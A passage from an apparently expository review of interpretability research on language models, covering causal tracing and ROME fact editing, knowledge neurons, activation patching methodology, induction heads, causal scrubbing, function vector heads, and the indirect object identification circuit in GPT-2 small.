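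From this they proposed that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and attention heads in later layers copy it to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Editing as confirmation

Tracing concerns activations, whereas a claim about storage concerns weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to rewrite single facts in the weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward part, *W*, as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. To make the key *k*\* return a new value *v*\*, ROME sets

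*W*new = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, with *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

ROME computes the key *k*\* by averaging the layer's activation at the last token of the subject's name over a sample of preceding texts. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. Multiplying the edited weight matrix *W*new by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The edit also uses a matrix *C*, which summarises the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, to keep the disturbance to other memories small.

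The tests used CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as a claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often its answers about similar subjects stayed correct.

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, rephrased | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
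| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, close to the traced site. Meng and colleagues took this agreement between editing and tracing as a sign of "an accurate understanding" of where and how the model stores facts.

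ROME's edits succeed partly because the method chooses *v*\* to be a layer output that makes the model give the new answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer's output can control the answer, which could be true even if the layer did not store the original fact.

### Editing where the fact is not

The agreement Meng and colleagues found was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Many traced to layers well outside the range that editors normally change, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds the place to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that trace to that layer.

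The tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well editing that layer would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression on the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so that comparison left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments, which are more informative, covered four editing methods and several goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added only about 3 points even for the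 goal that imitated it as closely as possible, which was to train the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

To explain why an edit can succeed in other layers, Hase and colleagues point out that a Transformer accumulates information over many layers, so a change in one may override what the others contribute. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. If that is right, a successful edit cannot show which layer held the fact beforehand. Meng and colleagues also cited evidence that swapping a Transformer's layers changes little, while Hase and colleagues cited evidence that it does great damage, which makes Hase and colleagues' explanation more surprising.

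Hase and colleagues did not dismiss tracing, which helped to reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the last subject token. ROME also works better at that token, on average, than at others. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, while editing shows where an intervention best changes the answer. On this view, an edit provides no further evidence for a traced location. This seems right, and it removes the main independent support for the claim that facts are stored there.

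### Knowledge neurons

Researchers had used editing to support an even more precise claim before ROME. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, reported that a few neurons in BERT's feed-forward layers express a particular fact. To find them for "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised each neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value *w̄* and added up the gradients of the probability of "Dublin":

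score = *w̄* ∫₀¹ ∂*P*(*αw̄*)/∂*w* d*α*.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons with high scores, then discarded those that appeared for too few rewordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They had adjusted the last filter until the average fell between two and five, so the small number is not a discovery.

The interventions by Dai and colleagues are better evidence. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activations lowered the probability by 1.5%. Dai and colleagues also rewrote the selected neurons' output weights to replace one fact with another. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. They described these edits as preliminary. When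 Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the original in 28.7% of cases, barely more than the 22.2% without an edit.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that", and one for the plural words "these" and "those". Grammar was about as concentrated as facts were, and in the same upper layers. Silencing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but usually accompanies plural ones, so the neuron partly tracks which words occur together. Editing the neurons changed which form BERT predicted in at most 5.2% of cases.

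The grammar result shows that finding a few influential neurons is poor evidence of a special memory for facts, since the search also finds such neurons for other behaviours. The method could still be right about facts. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

That conclusion depends partly on how one defines knowledge, but the results of their ROME tests do not. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still called Rome the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME changes an association in only one direction. The edited layer may well store something, but it is narrower than the fact that a sentence expresses.

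### Edits that spread too far

Edits could also affect unrelated facts. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. The edited model then completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt also mentioned the Louvre. CounterFact could not detect this problem because its questions about similar subjects did not mention the edited subject.

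Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore placed the edited statement in front of each question. The table shows the share of questions on which the model still preferred the correct answer to the edited one. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, original test | GPT-2 XL, edit mentioned | GPT-J, original test | GPT-J, edit mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
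| No edit | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited models also did worse on the new test, presumably because the prompt now contains the wrong answer. But ROME's score fell far more, taking it from roughly level with the other methods to last place. Specificity had been part of the argument that ROME edits the stored fact itself, and the original test had left out the situation in which ROME was most likely to fail.

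Measuring the side effects of edits remains difficult. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examined the questions used to measure them in zsRE, another standard dataset. Only about 33% of the expected answers matched Llama 3 8B's answers before any edit. On the other questions, a wrong answer after an edit does not show that the edit destroyed knowledge.

### Noise, word swaps and metrics

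Later work also found that the results of causal tracing could depend on how the prompt was corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the method in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject with a comparable name, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise to it. The effect of restoring the feed-forward parts at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with swapped names. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

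One reason may be that noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small, using a task about names for which other researchers had already traced a circuit. The heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they gave the two names in the sentence nearly equal attention (0.26 and 0.21). A swap also preserves more of the prompt's meaning. "The Colosseum" is still a landmark, so restoring an activation can only bring back what distinguishes the two buildings, whereas noise may also destroy the information that the subject is a building.

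The choice of metric matters too. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. An alternative is the logit difference, which subtracts the model's raw score for a wrong answer from its raw score for the right one:

LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome).

Researchers usually rescale the change in logit difference so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of patching feed-forward outputs across all layers, then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the subject's middle tokens.

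| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last subject token, which is central to Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, had the larger total effect. When noise was the corruption method and logit difference the metric, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. Another weakness of probability as a metric is that it cannot fall below zero. If corruption has already cut the right answer's probability to 0.03, a component that suppresses that answer can lower it by at most 0.03, so its effect is easy to miss.

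The number of layers restored at once also affects the result. Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward outputs in several adjacent layers together, and Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak from adding up single-layer effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring a whole window may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow through. In either case, the peak should be attributed to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

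Zhang and Nanda found that swapping words produced a sharper peak than adding noise in some arithmetic tasks, but they did not call the results with noise illusory. They recommended swapping words wherever a suitable replacement exists, measuring effects with the logit difference, and restoring single layers before trying windows of several layers. They also advised corrupting different words in turn, because each choice can trace different information. These are sensible defaults, but a claim about location is more convincing if it holds across several choices of corruption, metric, and window size.

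### Tracing in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) reports that effects peak at layer 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, are more concentrated in Qwen3 and are spread broadly in OLMo 2, so the site Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL does not transfer unchanged to other models. Other researchers check their choice of layer by testing edits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites Hase and colleagues as a reason for trying edits at many layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to select layers 3 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B, but also compares eight candidate ranges by editing the same 1,000 facts in each.

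*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows why it is worth checking whether tracing predicts where edits succeed. It studies LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in blanks. In LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success rose and fell together across layers (*ρ* = 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Gradients and ablation agreed with tracing in both models, so an error specific to tracing is unlikely to explain the weak correlation in Dream. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, not individual facts.

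Accounts of what ROME established still differ. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Meng and colleagues with first proving that models store facts in local, editable modules. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) says only that localised interventions can edit some forms of knowledge, which is as much as the editing results support. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) is hard to reconcile with storage in a single location.

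Rewording a prompt can change where tracing locates a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Although the three prompts were hand-picked, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that tracing finds a single layer where the model stores the fact.

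## Induction heads and learning from the prompt

Causal tracing can show that an attention head carries information to the end of a sentence, but not how the head selects it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained one kind of selection in terms of the model's weights. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, two attention heads can together predict B. The rule is the same for any A and B, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its prompt without changing its weights.

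### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Elhage and colleagues studied Transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. An attention head in such a network computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight from token *i* to token *j* is large if the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ), summing over all tokens *m* up to *i*.

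The head averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the vector of token *i*.

Suppose that "Dursley", which the network reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", appeared earlier in a text that now ends in "Mrs Durs". The network can complete the name in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token's predecessor to that token's vector. The vector of the earlier "ley" now records that "urs" came before it.
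2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information. The query of the latest "urs" therefore matches the key of the earlier "ley", not the key of the earlier "urs".
3. The induction head attends to "ley" and raises its score as the next token.

If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing. A one-layer network cannot follow this procedure, because no earlier head has added information about predecessors to the keys.

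Elhage and colleagues tested the account by giving a two-layer network a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, although statistics about which words usually follow others were useless. The researchers also combined each head's weights into one matrix for matching tokens and one for copying them. Both matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that tokens match themselves and raise their own scores. The researchers had chosen these heads for their strong connections to the previous-token head, but a strong connection can have the wrong sign, so the theory could have failed this test. They did not consider the result conclusive, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' scores.

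### Two claims and six arguments

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) claimed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form in Transformers of every size with more than one layer. They also hypothesized, based on what they called "preliminary and indirect evidence", that these heads might account for most in-context learning in larger models.

Because they could not read the mechanism from the weights of large models, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It has to attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

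token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500,

where the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, averaged over many texts.

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments, based on 34 models and more than 50,000 head ablations, and graded each one. The table shows their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The last two rows give their overall verdicts on this claim and on the weaker claim that induction heads account for some in-context learning.

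| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward parts | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
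| 4. Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| 5. The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | No grade | No grade | Analogy |
| Overall: most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
| Overall: some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |

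The first argument rests on a striking coincidence. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. For the second argument, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

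*k*ⱼ → *σ*(*a*)*k*ⱼ + (1 − *σ*(*a*))*k*ⱼ₋₁,

where *σ*(*a*) is a proportion between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of it.

The stronger evidence does not extend to large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them and sometimes only 15 snapshots from training, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. They also pointed out that models may learn at that stage to combine heads across layers, which would produce both induction heads and other mechanisms that use the prompt.

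The examples of abstract behaviour came from a model with 13 billion parameters. One induction head attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on the kinds of words, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kinds of words. But the translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally, so it barely meets the copying half of the definition. A few such heads also cannot show what produces most in-context learning.

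Later summaries were sometimes less careful than the original paper. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) credits Olsson and colleagues with showing that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning", without limiting the finding to small models.

### Causal scrubbing

Even in a two-layer model, ablating an induction head shows that the head matters, but not that it works by the three steps above. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test the whole explanation at once. The researcher first writes down which activations matter and what each one represents. The method then replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

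Suppose the hypothesis is that a network checks whether the first or second of three numbers is greater than 3, and that activation *A* represents the check on the first number. This check gives the same answer for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so exchanging *A* between them should not change the network's output. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement can come from any input. Redwood Research preferred such replacements to zeros or averages because they keep the activation's normal variation and remove only its connection to the current input.

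In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the researchers applied the method to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. They used ordinary web text, but only predictions after tokens for which induction is often useful. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when both heads received a different text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap it closed:

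share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / (0.213 − 0.160).

Under the simple hypothesis, queries and values come only from the tokens themselves, while keys come only from the previous-token head, which always attends to the token immediately before. The table shows the share recovered when the researchers tested queries, keys and values separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
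|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also keeps the actual attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
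| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head, such as after quotation marks | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account therefore leaves out most of what makes these heads useful, even in the kind of model where the evidence was strongest. The account improved when it allowed the heads to match several tokens, as when both "D" and "urs" have occurred before "ley", which extends the original idea without contradicting it. Some of the unexplained performance may also be unrelated to induction, because the researchers suspected that the heads had other functions.

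A higher score does not by itself make an explanation better. The version that recovered 91% scored higher partly because it left the attention of four heads unexplained, and a hypothesis in which every activation is relevant would recover 100%. The researchers preferred the 86% version because it explained more about how the model works. Scrubbing can also overrate an explanation that omits a component that counteracts the behaviour, and it cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

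When the researchers asked some contributors to the 2022 induction-heads paper to guess the simple account's score, their guesses were roughly right, so specialists already knew the account was incomplete. Few others took up the method. In later comments on the *Causal Scrubbing* post, the method's developers said this was partly because it makes explanations look bad, and admitted they were confused about how to interpret its percentages.

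### Function vector heads

Scrubbing tested how induction heads work, but not how much in-context learning they account for. The amount depends on what "in-context learning" means. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new case. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose the token-loss difference as a more general measure.

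Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found that models carry a compact representation, called a function vector, of a task demonstrated in the prompt. Adding this vector to the activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

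They gave each head an induction score, which was its average attention to the correct earlier token in repeated random sequences. For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the task:

score = *P*(right answer | shuffled, output replaced) − *P*(right answer | shuffled).

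The function vector score uses activation patching with an average in place of a single activation. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function vector score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors.

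Simple ablations of induction heads were misleading. Removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had reported. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads intact, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two ablations had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

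The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads only for where they attend. Testing partly on new tasks reduces this bias but does not remove it. The bias does not explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random ones, the result that damages the hypothesis more. The label "function vector head" identifies which heads carry information about the task but does not explain how they compute it.

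Yin and Steinhardt attributed the conflict with earlier work mainly to the choice of metric. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Their measurements of the loss at each position in a text help explain it. Removing function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the damage then stayed roughly level, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. The token-loss difference, which subtracts the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50, therefore cancels most of the effect of removing function vector heads. In the model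 with a standard design, removing these heads did more damage even late in the text, although the token-loss difference suggested that induction heads mattered more. In the other two models, which reused layers during training or within each run, induction heads eventually mattered more for late tokens.

### What copying accounts for

The claim that some heads behave as induction heads has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with prefix-matching scores of at least 0.869 in all eight small models it examined, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on artificial token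 sequences to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

*Reading Without a Reader* found that ablating the feed-forward part of the layer containing the top induction head hurt copying at least as much as ablating the head itself, so attention does not fully explain even copying.

In small attention-only models, the evidence still supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In larger models, it supports only the narrower claim that these heads are important for predicting text that repeats, not that they produce most few-shot learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this distinction by training a 1-billion-parameter model, Hapax, in which a token did not count towards the training loss if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text. This excluded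 31.7% of tokens, and the model's final accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect over the first 5,000 training steps.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that required more than copying, such as naming a capital. Hapax averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appeared among the examples. When the researchers removed examples containing the right answer, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Few-shot accuracy can therefore reflect copying unless researchers control for it.

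The sudden jump in token-loss difference that had linked induction heads to in-context learning was also absent in Hapax. It disappeared in the ordinary model too when Şahin and colleagues measured only tokens that copying could not predict. The jump therefore mostly reflected the onset of copying, and its timing is poor evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

Induction heads might still help few-shot learning develop. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. They suggested that induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. The Hapax result weakens that suggestion, since few-shot learning emerged at about the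 same time despite much less copying. But it does not rule the suggestion out, because Hapax still developed induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones.

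## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2

An induction head and its partner can continue a repeated sequence, but most language model behaviours need more parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a larger behaviour from input to output. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They described a circuit of 26 heads that performs it. This became the most studied circuit in any language model, and researchers who proposed new tests for circuits usually tried them on it.

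### The choice between two names

Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because a sentence can continue in many other ways. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small, presumably because the right name has to rank above every other token. The logit difference compares only the two names, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between them but not why it predicts a name at all.

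To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets every later component react, so it cannot distinguish a head that acts on the answer directly from one that acts through other heads. Path patching isolates one route from a sender head to a receiver, which can be the model's final output or the queries, keys or values of later heads. It uses a second prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names:

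1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its saved output, except the sender, which gets its output from the second prompt. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it respond as usual. The change in logit difference measures the importance of the route.

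The second step holds the other heads fixed, so they can't pass the change on. It doesn't fix the feed-forward layers, so a "direct" route may still run through them.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the final output. The table lists the classes of heads they found, roughly in the order the model computes them.

| Heads | Token at which they act | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (2) | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
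| Duplicate-token heads (3) | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads (4) | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers (3) | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers (2) | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
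| Backup name movers (8) | final "to" | Copy "Mary" if the name movers fail |

Together, these heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues proposed roles for the heads based on their attention patterns, then checked some of them with further experiments. To test whether name movers copy whatever they attend to, they passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. For name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

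The evidence for the S-inhibition heads is even better because it comes from an intervention whose direction of effect was predicted. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. They built prompts that changed each signal separately and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into runs on the original prompts. The table shows the resulting logit difference.

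| Signal for the repeated name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The results are close to the sum LD ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* and *t* are 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and *t* is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. How the heads encode position remained unclear. Adding words at the start of the sentence changed nothing, which suggests that the position signal depends on the distance between the two occurrences.

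If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause made the model rank "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads responded to the second "Mary" in ways they had not analysed.

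### Faithful, complete and minimal

These experiments test the heads a few at a time. To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with averages over prompts that had the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. This preserved grammatical information while removing information about the repeated name. *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when only the circuit *C* works normally, *M* is the whole model, and *M* ∖ *K* is the model without a set of heads *K*.

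| Test | What should hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)\| is small | 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | \|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)\| is small for every set *K* in the circuit | Small for random sets and whole classes, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a search |
| Minimality | For each head *v*, some set *K* makes \|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)\| large | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

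Completeness guards against the problem that *h*₁ and *h*₂ caused in the three-unit network. A circuit containing only *h*₁ is faithful there. But after removing *h*₁ from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has nothing left while the network still works, so the circuit is incomplete.

The IOI circuit failed this test. Checking every subset of 26 heads would take too long, so Wang and colleagues built sets one head at a time, choosing heads whose removal had a large effect. The worst set left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes and were little help in identifying what was missing.

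The minimality test is lenient because the researcher may choose a different set *K* for each head and the 1% threshold is low. Two of the backup heads only just exceeded it.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. Wang and colleagues built the simpler circuit from 13 of the heads, leaving out the negative and backup heads and some less clear-cut ones. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, probably because it lacked the heads that lower the score of "Mary". Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete than the larger circuit. Under the stricter search, both did about equally badly.

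Wang and colleagues listed other gaps. They had skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and they had treated the feed-forward layers as background. Removing any one feed-forward layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads cannot do the task alone. They also mentioned "remaining gaps in our understanding" in the abstract, which was unusually frank for a circuit paper in 2022.

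### Heads that step in after an ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had found every name mover, they disabled all three, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the model with those heads disabled revealed other heads that now raised the score of "Mary". Four of the eight they selected resembled name movers, while the rest behaved in more varied ways, such as copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop spare capacity.

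McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled out dropout as a necessary cause by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of the ablated layer's output.

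Later layers were making up the difference. Ablating the attention heads in layer 18, for example, made those in layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the preferred answer's logit, but lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer is ablated. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly adds 10 to the logit may lower the logit by only 3.

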